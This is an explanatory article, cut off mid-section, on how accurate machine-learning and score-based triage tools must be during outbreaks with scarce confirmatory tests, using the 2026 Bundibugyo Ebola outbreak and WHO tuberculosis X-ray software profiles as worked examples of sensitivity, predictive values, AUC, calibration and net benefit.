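# Machine-learning triage in disease outbreaks when confirmatory tests are scarce: how accurate is accurate enough, and how to use it safely

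## Triage when laboratory tests run short, and how a tool's accuracy is measured

In the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as happens sooner or later in most large epidemics, patients arrived faster than laboratories could test them, and staff had to decide where to put each one before any result came back. This sorting is called triage. A triage tool estimates a patient's risk from what staff already know, such as symptoms, age and exposure. It may be a points score on a card, a machine-learning model or, more recently, a language model. Staff use it during the hours or days before the confirmatory test result arrives. That test, usually PCR, detects the pathogen's genetic material in a sample, and the tool does not replace it. People disagree about how accurate a triage tool has to be before anyone should act on its estimate.

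The cause of the outbreak is Bundibugyo virus, one of several virus species that produce Ebola disease. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April, according to the timeline in Akem and Oben's *Operational epidemiology of the early phase* (2026), which is based on official reports. WUWF's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, dates the first laboratory tests to 30 April, in the provincial capital Bunia. Technicians there used GeneXpert, an automated machine that detects viral genetic material and that the country mainly relies on for Ebola surveillance. The results were negative, as were those from more samples a couple of weeks later.

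The machine was working as designed, but its Ebola cartridge targets the Zaire species, which has caused most recorded outbreaks, and does not detect Bundibugyo. Akande, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, count 20 negative samples from one health zone. They suspect that these results did harm by lowering clinicians' suspicion of Ebola and steering them towards malaria. As cases mounted, officials sent samples to the national reference laboratory in Kinshasa, a journey of about 3,000 km according to Akande and colleagues, or more than 2,000 km according to WHO Africa's *Decentralized testing speeds up Ebola response*. On 14 May the laboratory found a non-Zaire Ebola virus in eight of 13 samples. Sequencing identified the species within 16 hours. This was 20 days after the first known symptoms.

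After that the problem was volume. By 27 May the country had 906 suspected cases and 125 confirmed ones, and 126 of the 774 samples collected were still waiting for a test. In June, Reuters' *Ebola testing stalled in three Congo labs due to shortages, says WHO* (2026) reported that three laboratories lacked the materials to run any tests. *Interpreting Test Positivity, Testing Volume, and Sample Backlog* (2026), a study of the daily situation reports, found that the number of pending results in North Kivu province rose from 42 to 193 in four days, with some delays of more than five days. How long a result took depended heavily on where the patient was. A technician in Bunia told NPR that results came within one to twelve hours of a sample's arrival, but moving the sample could take days.

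Capacity then grew quickly. Health agencies placed small automated machines called RadiOne, which give a result in under an hour, in towns close to the outbreak. By late August, 19 laboratories, up from one at the start, could together test more than 3,000 samples a day for the virus. Treatment beds rose from fewer than ten to more than 1,300 over the same period, according to WHO figures in Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola cases top 5,500* (2026). The epidemic grew too, with 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths as of 2 December, the latest count in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

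Triage often lacks tests that are fast and close to patients, and extra laboratory capacity only partly fixes that. In June, Nichols, de Nooy and colleagues (2026) at Boston University estimated in *BDBV Diagnostic Procurement Brief* that roughly 20,000 rapid tests a week would be needed. The estimate barely changed whether case numbers rose or fell, presumably because most people who seek care for a fever have something else. By August, 19 laboratories could handle more than 3,000 samples a day, or over 21,000 a week, which on paper met that demand. But the brief counted tests that give a result at the clinic, and PCR took about four days at the time. Akande and colleagues note that even after the expansion, reliable testing stayed inside hospitals and laboratories and did not reach the places where patients first seek help. In the three weeks from 28 October, 452 of 720 deaths happened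 outside treatment centres, which WHO interprets as a sign of late detection.

Staff also cannot identify early Bundibugyo disease from symptoms alone, because it causes fever, headache and weakness, as do malaria and typhoid. The bleeding that people associate with Ebola appeared in only about 10% of patients in the first groups that clinicians described, according to the minutes of a July expert meeting, ANRS's *Emergency CORC Filovirus Meeting* (2026). *Case of Bundibugyo Virus Disease in Goma* describes a 35-year-old woman who developed a fever and was treated for malaria. Four days later she had bloody diarrhoea and received a drug for possible amoebic dysentery. A PCR test found the virus only after she got worse and entered hospital. The best clue was that she had recently accompanied the body of a possible Ebola victim to Goma for burial. None of her relatives or carers at the hospital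 fell ill.

A tool that gave weight to exposure might have caught her. It would have had less information about most other patients, because about 80% of those newly confirmed in July were not on any contact list, according to a WHO official cited in Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola cases top 2,000 amid WHO warning of hidden toll* (2026).

Rapid antigen tests, which detect viral protein and need no laboratory, are the obvious alternative to a score or a model, and experts disagree about them in much the same way as they do about predictive models. *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (MSF Access, 2026), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, judged the existing tests, all designed for the Zaire species, too weak to support early triage for other species. Participants at the ANRS meeting accepted that such tests will always miss some patients but thought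 they could be valuable in triage because they catch the most infectious ones, provided that negative results are followed up with PCR where necessary. The disagreement may be partly about what the test is for.

### Three jobs, and what a mistake costs in each

Staff can use a triage tool to decide whom to isolate, whom to test first, or whom to monitor and treat most closely. In each use, the tool can miss someone it should flag or flag someone it should not, but the harm from each error varies greatly with the use.

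When a tool is used to decide which patients to isolate, either kind of error can lead to new infections. If it misses an infected patient, that patient goes to a general ward and may infect other patients and staff. Health workers made up 16 of the country's first 125 confirmed cases. If the tool flags an uninfected patient, that patient takes up a scarce bed. *Field Investigation of the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Disease (BDBV) Outbreak* (Milambo and Ngandu, 2026) reports that treatment centres in Ituri, the worst-hit province, were 97.3% full in July. The greater harm is to the patient. Somebody with malaria may spend days in a ward alongside people who have Ebola, and may catch it there. Nichols and colleagues list both this and the missed case in the general ward among the harms of deciding without test results. They add that fear keeps people away from clinics they need for malaria, pneumonia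 or childbirth. The risk of infection in isolation is much smaller in single rooms than in a shared ward, so the same tool with the same error rate is safer to use where patients have their own rooms.

Triage errors do less harm when a tool only decides whom to test first and everyone is eventually tested. A missed patient waits longer for a test, and tracing of that patient's contacts starts later. A false alarm moves an uninfected person up the queue, so someone else waits longer. The test results then correct both errors. If reagents run out, however, people at the back of the queue may never be tested, so a low score can amount to a decision not to test.

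Who should be tested first may also depend on where patients are waiting. Among people still at home or in a general ward, those most likely to have the disease are the most urgent to test. But when all suspected patients are already in a shared isolation ward, those least likely to have the disease may gain most from a quick result, because a negative test lets them leave. When the local machines arrived, WHO's acting representative in the country said that ruling out suspected cases quickly helps prevent stigma and frees resources for confirmed patients.

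Choosing whom to monitor or treat most closely usually calls for a prognostic model, which estimates the probability of a later outcome such as death, rather than a diagnostic model, which estimates the probability that a patient is infected now. A model can be good at one of these predictions and useless at the other. For example, a patient with severe malaria may be at high risk of dying but pose no risk of spreading Ebola. In prognostic triage, a miss is a patient who deteriorates while staff are attending to others, and a false alarm takes attention away from a sicker patient. Bundibugyo disease has no approved specific treatment, so closer attention means supportive care with fluids, correction of blood salts, monitoring and oxygen. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* describes this care as the foundation of management.

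### One thousand suspects

To see how accuracy is measured, suppose 1,000 suspected cases arrive at a treatment centre. A suspected case is a patient who meets the outbreak's case definition, a list of symptoms and exposures, but has no test result yet. Staff use a tool that flags some of these patients as probably infected.

Sensitivity is the share of infected patients whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients whom it does not flag. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 90% of infected patients and 30% of uninfected ones. Agencies generally use these two measures when they set a minimum standard for a test's accuracy in advance, in a document called a target product profile. To estimate how likely a flagged patient is to be infected, a nurse also needs to know the prevalence among suspected patients, meaning the share of them who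 are infected.

If the prevalence is 2%, 20 of the 1,000 patients are infected. The tool flags 18 of them and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 30% of the 980 uninfected patients, or 294. Of the 312 flagged patients, 18 are infected, or about 6%. If the prevalence is 20%, 200 patients are infected. The tool flags 180 of them and misses 20, and it wrongly flags 240 of the 800 uninfected patients. Of the 420 flagged patients, about 43% are infected.

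These last percentages are positive predictive values, the share of flagged patients who are infected. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are not infected, falls from 99.7% at the lower prevalence to 96.6% at the higher one. With the same tool, then, a flag becomes more trustworthy as prevalence rises, while the absence of a flag becomes less so.

Real prevalences span much of this range. *Interpreting Test Positivity, Testing Volume, and Sample Backlog* found that 7.3% of samples in North Kivu and 32.1% in Ituri were positive over June and July. The table includes both in the example.

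| Prevalence among 1,000 suspects | Infected | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Infected among flagged | Infected among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 294 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 7.3% (North Kivu) | 73 | 7 | 278 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 240 | 43% | 3.4% |
| 32.1% (Ituri) | 321 | 32 | 204 | 59% | 6.3% |

The share of positive samples is only a rough proxy for prevalence, because it depends on whom staff choose to test and includes repeat samples from some patients. In July, the daily share in Ituri ranged from 13.3% to 51.3%. If those figures matched the prevalence among suspected cases arriving for triage, a patient flagged by this tool would have had a 32% chance of being infected on the lowest day and a 76% chance on the highest.

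Likelihood ratios give a quick way to recalculate the probability of infection when prevalence changes. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of infection. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the share of uninfected patients who get flagged, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. For no flag, it is the share of infected patients missed divided by the specificity, here 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7. A prevalence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. A flag raises the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, the same 43% as before. No flag lowers them to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3.4%.

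By this measure, the tool in the example is modest. Tripling the odds is useful when they start at 1 to 4 but does little when they start at 1 to 49. The GeneXpert negatives in Bunia were even less informative. The test could not detect the circulating virus, so it came back negative for infected and uninfected patients alike. A negative result therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the odds of Bundibugyo. Clinicians could not have known this, because the ratio they had reason to expect came from another virus species.

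A tool's likelihood ratio is only roughly a fixed property. Its formula does not include prevalence, but it is calculated from sensitivity and specificity, which both depend on which patients are tested. The experts at the ANRS meeting noted, for example, that rapid antigen tests are less sensitive in patients with less virus in their samples, so sensitivity measured in people in the worst days of illness will overstate how well the test works for those who come in early.

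### Why a single percentage misleads

News reports and product pages often say that a model is "74% accurate", or 95%. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all patients, infected and uninfected, whom the tool classifies correctly. At 2% prevalence, the tool in the example classifies about 704 of 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 70.4%. A rule that flags nobody would be 98% accurate, because it classifies all 980 uninfected patients correctly, even though it misses every infected person. At 20% prevalence, the tool's accuracy is 74%, still lower than the 80% for a rule that flags nobody.

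Two tools can also have the same accuracy but make very different errors. At 20% prevalence, a second tool with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 85% would correctly classify 60 infected patients and 680 uninfected ones, which again gives an accuracy of 74%. It would miss 140 infected patients where the original tool misses 20. But it would wrongly flag 120 people instead of 240, which could matter a lot if flagged people share a ward with Ebola patients. Which tool is better depends on how many false alarms one is prepared to accept to avoid a miss. Accuracy gives both errors equal weight, and there is no good reason to think they are equally bad in any of the three jobs.

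Many models give each patient a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose a cut-off, the score at or above which a patient is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve) so that the evaluation doesn't depend on one cut-off. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen infected patient above a randomly chosen uninfected one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The yes-or-no tool in the example has an AUC of 0.80.

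AUC suits ordering a queue for testing, because it measures how well a model ranks patients. It is a weaker guide for isolation, where staff use a single cut-off, probably one with high sensitivity. A model can have a respectable AUC and still do badly at that cut-off. Anyone judging a tool for isolation should look at its sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off staff will use, and at the prevalence where they will use it.

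AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. If a model's developers halved every probability it produces, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% chance of infection would appear to have a 20% chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% chance, about 20 in 100 turn out to be infected. Calibration matters when staff act on the probability itself, for instance by isolating everyone above the threshold at which isolation does more good than harm. A model can easily lose calibration when it is used in a new place. One fitted to suspects in Ituri, where about a third of samples were positive, would probably overestimate most patients' chances in North Kivu, even if it ranked them just as well.

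## The view that a tool must meet a fixed minimum accuracy

One way to decide how accurate a triage tool must be is to set the requirements before anyone needs it, as target product profiles do. A profile usually gives a minimum and a preferred sensitivity and specificity for a particular use. On the strictest version of this view, staff should not use a tool that falls below the minimum, however much they want one.

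Akande and colleagues argue that Ebola testing needs such profiles because, without them, developers have no clear target, regulators no agreed standard and buyers no benchmark. Only Zaire ebolavirus has a published profile. They want profiles that cover every known Ebola species, along with reference materials that laboratories can use to check new tests between outbreaks. WHO reasoned similarly in 2014, when it described its ideal Ebola test in detail partly to lower the barriers that diagnostic companies faced, according to Infection Control Today's *WHO says rapid sensitive safe and simple Ebola diagnostic tests are needed*.

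A fixed minimum also helps officials resist pressure to adopt a weak tool. During an outbreak, almost any tool can look better than none, and officials have little time to examine the evidence. They will find it easier to reject a weak product if a standard already exists than if they have to set one while the manufacturer waits for a decision.

It is hard to tell how much a profile helps developers. Researchers developed many Ebola tests after WHO published its Zaire profile, according to *Cost-effectiveness of incorporating Ebola prediction score tools and rapid diagnostic tests* (Tshomba, Mukadi-Bamuleka and colleagues, 2023), but the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 had also created a large demand for them. Akande and colleagues themselves attribute the good supply of Zaire tests to that demand. They cite a database of 94 candidate products for filoviruses (the family that includes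 Ebola), and none specifically targets Bundibugyo. A profile alone would probably not have changed that, which may be why they also ask for sustained investment.

### The minimum for Ebola tests

WHO and seven partner organisations issued the *Target Product Profile for Zaïre ebolavirus rapid, simple test* (2014) on 3 October 2014, when the epidemic had reached 7,203 reported cases. The only Ebola profile was therefore issued during the emergency, rather than agreed as a standard beforehand. It covers tests for patients who arrive with a fever at small clinics with little or no laboratory equipment.

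The acceptable level is a sensitivity above 95%, for a test whose results still need confirmation by another test. The desired level is above 98%, for a test that staff can act on without confirmation. Both levels require a specificity above 99%. The profile labels this figure "analytical specificity", which normally describes whether a test reacts to other microbes or substances in the laboratory, but Tshomba and colleagues treat it as ordinary specificity.

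Among the 1,000 suspected cases in the earlier example, a test with exactly 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 190 of the 200 infected patients at 20% prevalence and wrongly flag 8 of the other 800. At 2% prevalence, it would find 19 of 20 and wrongly flag about 10, so about two-thirds of the flagged patients would be infected, compared with 6% for the tool in the example.

In *Predictive values of Ebola RDTs and implications for decision-makers* (2015), WHO considered a rapid diagnostic test (RDT) for antigen with 92% sensitivity and a lower specificity, 85%. At 20% prevalence, 60.5% of its positive results are correct, but at 2.5% prevalence only 13.6% are. False positives outnumber true ones when prevalence is below about 14%. The share of samples that were positive in North Kivu in June and July 2026 was about half that. WHO feared that so many false alarms would undermine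 trust in the tests and in the wider response. It therefore advised against widespread use of rapid tests that fall short of the profile, though it accepted that they might help in some special settings.

Repeat testing also corrects false negatives better than false positives. A false negative usually means the sample held too little virus for the test to detect, and another test one to three days later will probably find it. A false positive usually means the test reacted to something else in the sample, which will probably be in the next sample too.

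### Why a triage test can have a lower minimum

For tuberculosis (TB), WHO accepts much lower figures. Its original 2014 profile for a TB triage test set a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the same as the tool in the example, and preferred 95% and 80%. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) replaced those targets with three sets, one for each of three ways of using a test.

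| Use of the test | Minimum (sensitivity / specificity) | Preferred (sensitivity / specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| TB triage (2014) | 90% / 70% | 95% / 80% |
| TB, single screening test with high sensitivity and specificity (2025) | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| TB, one of two screening tests (2025) | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| TB, single screening test with high specificity for places with little health care (2025) | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |
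| Zaire ebolavirus, rapid test (2014) | 95% / 99% | 98% / 99% |

The TB figures for specificity can be low because a positive result only sends the patient for a further test. Suppose a triage tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity is followed by a confirmatory test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and their errors are independent. The tool wrongly flags 30% of uninfected people, but the confirmatory test clears all but 1% of those, so 0.3% of uninfected people are wrongly diagnosed and the combined specificity is 99.7%. The combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, which is lower than that of either test, because patients the tool misses never get the confirmatory test and the confirmatory test misses some of the rest. When a test replaces the confirmatory test, no later test corrects its false positives or its missed cases.

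WHO derived its 2025 figures from a model with two main requirements. The whole sequence of tests should find at least 60% of people with TB in a population, or 50% for the high-specificity option. About 5% of those who go on to the diagnostic test should have TB, because that is roughly the prevalence at which researchers have evaluated diagnostic tests.

At a prevalence of 1%, 10 people in 1,000 have TB. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 9 of them and 198 people without TB, so about 4.3% of those flagged have TB, close to the target. At the 2014 minimum of 70% specificity, it would flag 297 people without TB, and the share would fall to 2.9%. The minimum is now higher because WHO puts more emphasis on screening whole communities, where few people have TB. No test in the model could meet both requirements at a prevalence of 0.1%.

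The expert panel also used its own judgement. It first considered a specificity of 50% for the test in the two-step approach and a sensitivity of 50% for the high-specificity test, but only 72% and 68% of members agreed, respectively, and consensus required 80%. The panel then raised both figures to 60% because it thought 50% specificity would lead to too many unnecessary tests and 50% sensitivity would miss too many patients.

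WHO calls the criteria "indicative rather than absolute" and expects trade-offs with cost and practicality. For example, it would accept a test that misses 40% of people with TB if the test is cheap and simple enough to use in places that existing tools do not reach. That minimum depends partly on what would happen without the test, which might trouble someone who thinks minimums should be strictly fixed.

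The case for a low specificity also depends on the follow-up test being available. If a clinic runs out of confirmatory tests, nobody corrects the false alarms, and a specificity of 70% does more harm than the panel expected. The 2025 profiles are little help there, because WHO says anyone with TB symptoms should go straight to a diagnostic test. The 2014 triage figures are probably a better guide for clinics with too few tests to do that.

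In the Ebola profile, by contrast, a follow-up test lowers the required sensitivity but leaves the required specificity at 99%. Presumably the reasoning was that confirmatory tests would also catch some of the patients the first test missed, and that even a temporary false alarm is serious if it puts someone in a ward with Ebola patients.

### How X-ray software measures up

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* (Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues, 2026) calls TB triage from chest X-rays the most mature example of AI that speeds up care at a bottleneck. The software scores a digital X-ray for signs of TB, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, and a score above the cut-off can lead to further tests. It also marks the suspicious areas on a second image, according to *Computer-aided detection or artificial intelligence for chest X-ray*, from Malaysia's Ministry of Health.

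WHO (2021) recommended that programmes may use such software in place of human readers, for both screening and triage, in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on three evaluations, which WHO rated as low-certainty evidence. WHO compared the software's specificity at a chosen cut-off with the accuracy of human readers of X-rays in the same studies. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the results could only be given as ranges because methodological problems prevented WHO from combining them. WHO therefore recommended the software because it performed about as well as human readers, not because it met the triage profile.

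Researchers have measured products against the profile in separate comparisons. In one that Caliman-Sturdza and colleagues describe, five commercial products read 23,954 chest X-rays. All five outperformed the radiologists, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.91. A product meets the profile if its sensitivity and specificity both reach the minimum at some cut-off, which AUC alone can't show. The simplest check is to lower the cut-off until sensitivity reaches 90% and then see whether specificity is still at least 70%, or 80% under the stricter 2025 figure for a single test.

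A South African evaluation compared 12 products and found larger differences. The best two had AUCs near 0.9. Some products kept their sensitivity above 90% over a wide range of cut-offs, so a clinic's poor choice of cut-off would matter less with them. Accuracy was lower in older adults, people with HIV and people with previous TB. In a country like South Africa, a product that meets the minimum on average could therefore fall below it for many of the patients who most need the test.

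WHO has since tried to standardize the comparison. Its draft requirements for manufacturers, *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024), include a comparison with a panel of at least three radiologists, on X-rays that weren't used to train the software and that should come from at least two WHO regions. The recommended sample is more than 3,100 people for a triage study, where WHO assumes that 10% have TB, and more than 15,350 for a screening study, where it assumes 2%. Either sample would include a little over 300 people with TB, and studies with fewer can't measure sensitivity very precisely.

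In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit products for independent evaluation. FIND, a diagnostics non-profit, tested them on its own validation platform, and WHO's advisers reviewed the results. Six products met WHO's performance standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of WHO's announcement. By then, manufacturers had released new versions of all three products on which the 2021 recommendation was based. Such updates are a good argument for a standing minimum, because evaluators can reapply it whenever the software changes.

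Even with an approved product, each site has to choose its own cut-off. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of TB, and the chance of TB at that score can differ between products and groups of patients. If many local patients have lung scars from earlier TB, a cut-off that worked elsewhere may flag too many people. A 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*, is meant to help programmes choose a cut-off.

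A site can, in principle, run the software on a sample of local patients, give all of them the reference test, and work out sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off. But programmes often give the reference test only to people whose X-rays look abnormal, so they don't know how many cases they missed. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) identifies this as a major difficulty and suggests using data from TB prevalence surveys instead.

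The number of available tests matters too. Suppose a clinic X-rays 500 people a week, 50 of whom have TB, and has 100 diagnostic tests. At 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the software flags 180 people, 45 of whom have TB. If staff test 100 of the 180 at random, they will reach about 25 people with TB. They will probably reach more by testing the 100 with the highest scores, which amounts to raising the cut-off. But sensitivity will then almost certainly fall below 90%, even though the product meets the profile.

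### What a minimum lets through and what it keeps out

A minimum sensitivity on its own is easy to meet, because lowering a model's cut-off can raise its sensitivity, and a rule that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

Okiyama, Aoki and colleagues (2026) provide a less extreme example in *A 3-Tier AI Model for COVID-19 Triage Using Pharyngeal Images*. Their model uses throat photographs, symptoms, vital signs and other routine information to rate the suspicion of COVID-19 as high, medium or low. They trained it on 2,133 patients and tested it on 696 others at 26 Japanese institutions between December 2023 and March 2024. PCR found the virus in 247 (35.5%) of the 696.

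When the researchers counted both high and medium ratings as positive, sensitivity was 93.9%, which met the TB minimum but not the Ebola one. Specificity was 19.6%. The model flagged 593 of the 696 patients, and 39.1% of those were infected, barely more than the 35.5% among all patients. A flag multiplied the odds of infection by only about 1.17. Flagging the same share of patients (85%) at random would have given an expected sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 15%.

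A low rating was more informative, but not enough to rule out infection. Of the 103 patients with a low rating, 15 were infected, or about one in seven. Okiyama and colleagues still suggest that clinicians could rule out COVID-19 in such patients without further testing. They also estimate that 96.7% to 98.4% of patients with a low rating would be uninfected where the prevalence is 5% to 10%. But at those prevalences, 90% to 95% of all patients are uninfected, so the estimates are high mostly because the prevalence is low.

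Supporters of fixed minimums can fairly reply that profiles set minimums for both sensitivity and specificity. The throat model would have failed such a standard at either of two cut-offs. At the looser one, its specificity was 19.6%, far below even the 60% that WHO accepts for a test in the two-step TB approach. When only high ratings counted as positive, specificity rose to 94.4%, but sensitivity fell to 24.7% and the model missed 186 of the 247 infected patients.

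A harder problem is that many tools have no profile to meet. WHO wrote the 2025 TB profiles to cover any technology, including software that analyses images or sounds, and decided against a separate profile for X-ray software. But for Ebola, the Zaire profile describes tests on blood or other samples such as saliva, so it doesn't fit a model that predicts infection from symptoms and exposure. Bundibugyo has no profile for any kind of test.

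If staff applied the Zaire figures to every tool, they might have nothing left to use. Tshomba and colleagues give 98% sensitivity and 37% specificity for a points score based on symptoms and exposure, at one cut-off, and 87.4% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity for a rapid antigen test. The score meets only the sensitivity requirement, and the test meets only the specificity requirement. Combining them doesn't help much. If staff isolate only patients who are positive on both, and the errors are independent, sensitivity falls to about 86%. If they isolate anyone who is positive on either, specificity stays at about 37%.

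Without these tools, staff would still have to sort patients, probably with WHO's case definition. Tshomba and colleagues put its sensitivity at 81.5% and its specificity at 35.7%, so the points score looks better on both measures, although the figures come from different studies. A supporter of the minimum could answer that a score which flags 63% of uninfected suspects should not decide on its own who enters an isolation ward, whatever it replaces. That objection is reasonable for isolation but much weaker when the score is used to decide whom to test first.

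## The view that a tool is good enough if it beats the alternative

Staff who reject a triage tool as too inaccurate still have to sort patients by some other means, such as WHO's case definition, their own judgement or the order of arrival, and those methods lead to mistakes too. On this view, a tool is good enough if it leads to decisions that do more good, on average, than the ones staff would make without it, even if it doesn't reach a particular sensitivity or specificity.

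Judging a tool by whether it beats the alternative requires finding out how good the alternative is. A weak tool can meet this standard if the alternative is worse, and an accurate one can fail it if staff would have made the same decisions anyway.

### How accurate the WHO case definition is

WHO defines a suspected Ebola case as, roughly, a person with a sudden fever and either bleeding or at least three other symptoms, such as headache, muscle pain and fatigue. A 2020 review by Caleo, Theocharaki and colleagues, *Clinical and epidemiological performance of WHO Ebola case definitions*, pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 35.7%, which means the definition wrongly flags about 64% of uninfected people. A match therefore multiplies the odds of infection by only about 1.3.

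Individual studies have produced quite different figures. *Sensitivity and Specificity of Suspected Case Definition* (Hsu, Champaloux and colleagues, 2018) examined records of 2,847 people in Guinea. *Development of Ebola virus disease prediction scores* (Tshomba, Mukadi-Bamuleka and colleagues, 2022) used records of 10,432 people with suspected Ebola from the Butembo area of North Kivu, 651 of whom had the disease.

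| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor by which a match multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six studies, pooled | 81.5% | 35.7% | 1.3 |
| Children under 13, one study | 98% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Guinea, 2014 | 68.9% | 49.6% | 1.4 |
| Butembo, 2018–2020 | 61.6% | 76.4% | 2.6 |

Part of the variation comes from the definitions, which officials adapt to each outbreak. The one used in Butembo did not include contact with an Ebola patient, and 250 of the 651 infected people did not meet it. Response teams evidently didn't rely on it alone, because they also tested thousands of people who did not meet it. The real alternative to a tool may therefore be closer to isolating every suspect. Ardiet, Komanda and colleagues describe a standard practice in which anyone who meets the broad definition is isolated for more than 48 hours and tested twice.

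Caleo and colleagues suggest that adding intense fatigue and contact history would improve the definition. They warn that this depends on the trust of affected communities, presumably because people will report a contact only if they trust the person asking.

### From two harms to a threshold

To compare a tool with these alternatives, one has to weigh missed patients against wrongly isolated ones. Suppose that isolating an infected patient does an amount of good B, compared with leaving that patient at home or in a general ward, and that isolating an uninfected patient does an amount of harm H. For a patient whose chance of infection is q, the expected good of isolation is q × B and the expected harm is (1 − q) × H. Isolation is worthwhile when the expected good is larger, which happens when the odds of infection, q/(1 − q), exceed H/B. The probability at which the two are equal is the threshold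 probability:

p = H / (H + B)

For example, if isolating an infected patient does nine times as much good as isolating an uninfected one does harm, the threshold is 10%. Staff who use that threshold accept isolating up to nine uninfected patients for each infected one. Pauker and Kassirer set out this way of reasoning about medical treatment in 1975. The ratio of good to harm is a value judgement. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes it as typically subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients.

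In 2006 Vickers and Elkin used the threshold to score whole tools. Measures such as AUC and calibration say little about clinical value, and a full decision analysis is too unwieldy for routine use, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Their method falls between the two. It calculates a tool's net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients assessed, TP is the number of infected patients flagged, FP is the number of uninfected patients flagged, and p is the threshold probability. The weight p/(1 − p) equals H/B, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as correct isolations. Isolating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A tool is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of isolating nobody, isolating everybody, and any other available method.

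The tool in the earlier example flags 180 of 200 infected patients and 240 of 800 uninfected ones. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a correct isolation, so the tool's net benefit is 0.18 − 0.24/9, or 0.153. The net benefit of isolating everybody is 0.2 − 0.8/9, or 0.111. The tool is better by the equivalent of 42 correct isolations per 1,000 suspected cases. At a threshold of 3%, false alarms count for much less, and isolating everybody is slightly better, with a net benefit of 0.175 compared with 0.173 for the tool.

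A tool that gives a yes or no beats isolating everybody if the chance of infection among unflagged patients is below the threshold for isolation, and it beats isolating nobody if the chance among flagged patients is above it. At 20% prevalence, those chances are 3.4% and 43%, so the tool helps anyone whose threshold lies in between. At 2% prevalence, they are 0.3% and 6%, so someone with a threshold of 10% should ignore the tool, because even flagged patients are too unlikely to be infected to justify isolation.

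Prevalence should also affect the choice of cut-off. One study in the review by Caleo and colleagues tested a score for children in Sierra Leone at two points in the 2014–2016 epidemic. A low, sensitive cut-off worked better when 77% of suspects tested positive, and a high, specific one worked better when 4% did.

### Why supporters of this view reject a fixed minimum

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 measures of model performance in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They recommend always reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. They argue that good ranking and good calibration alone never justify using a model, and that there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful.

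They also criticise minimum sensitivities. Requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers "seems reasonable at face value", they write, but has no basis in decision theory. The threshold needed to reach 90% depends on the model's specificity and the prevalence, so the same requirement could lead to a few unnecessary operations per cancer in one hospital and dozens in another. They object for the same reason to the common research practice of choosing the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats the two as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

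Their own example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. In 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, a threshold of 10% flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumours. The net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone extensive surgery. The model was imperfectly calibrated, with 23% more cancers than it predicted. Clinicians from different countries favoured thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Across that range, the model had a higher net benefit than giving extensive surgery to everyone or to no one, so the disagreement didn't affect whether to use it.

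A supporter of fixed minimums could object that developers who are free to choose the threshold can look at a tool's results first and then pick a ratio of harms that makes it look useful. That is a real danger, and the best protection is to agree on a range of thresholds before anyone sees the results. The two views are then closer than they seem, because a minimum sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from a threshold and a prevalence. The remaining difference is that a fixed minimum isn't recalculated when prevalence changes.

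### A triage algorithm from the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak

In *Rapid Decision Algorithm for Patient Triage during Ebola Outbreaks* (2024), Ardiet and colleagues describe one of the best-documented tools of this kind. They built it from records of suspected cases at 30 treatment, transit and isolation centres in Ituri and North Kivu, where the Zaire species was circulating.

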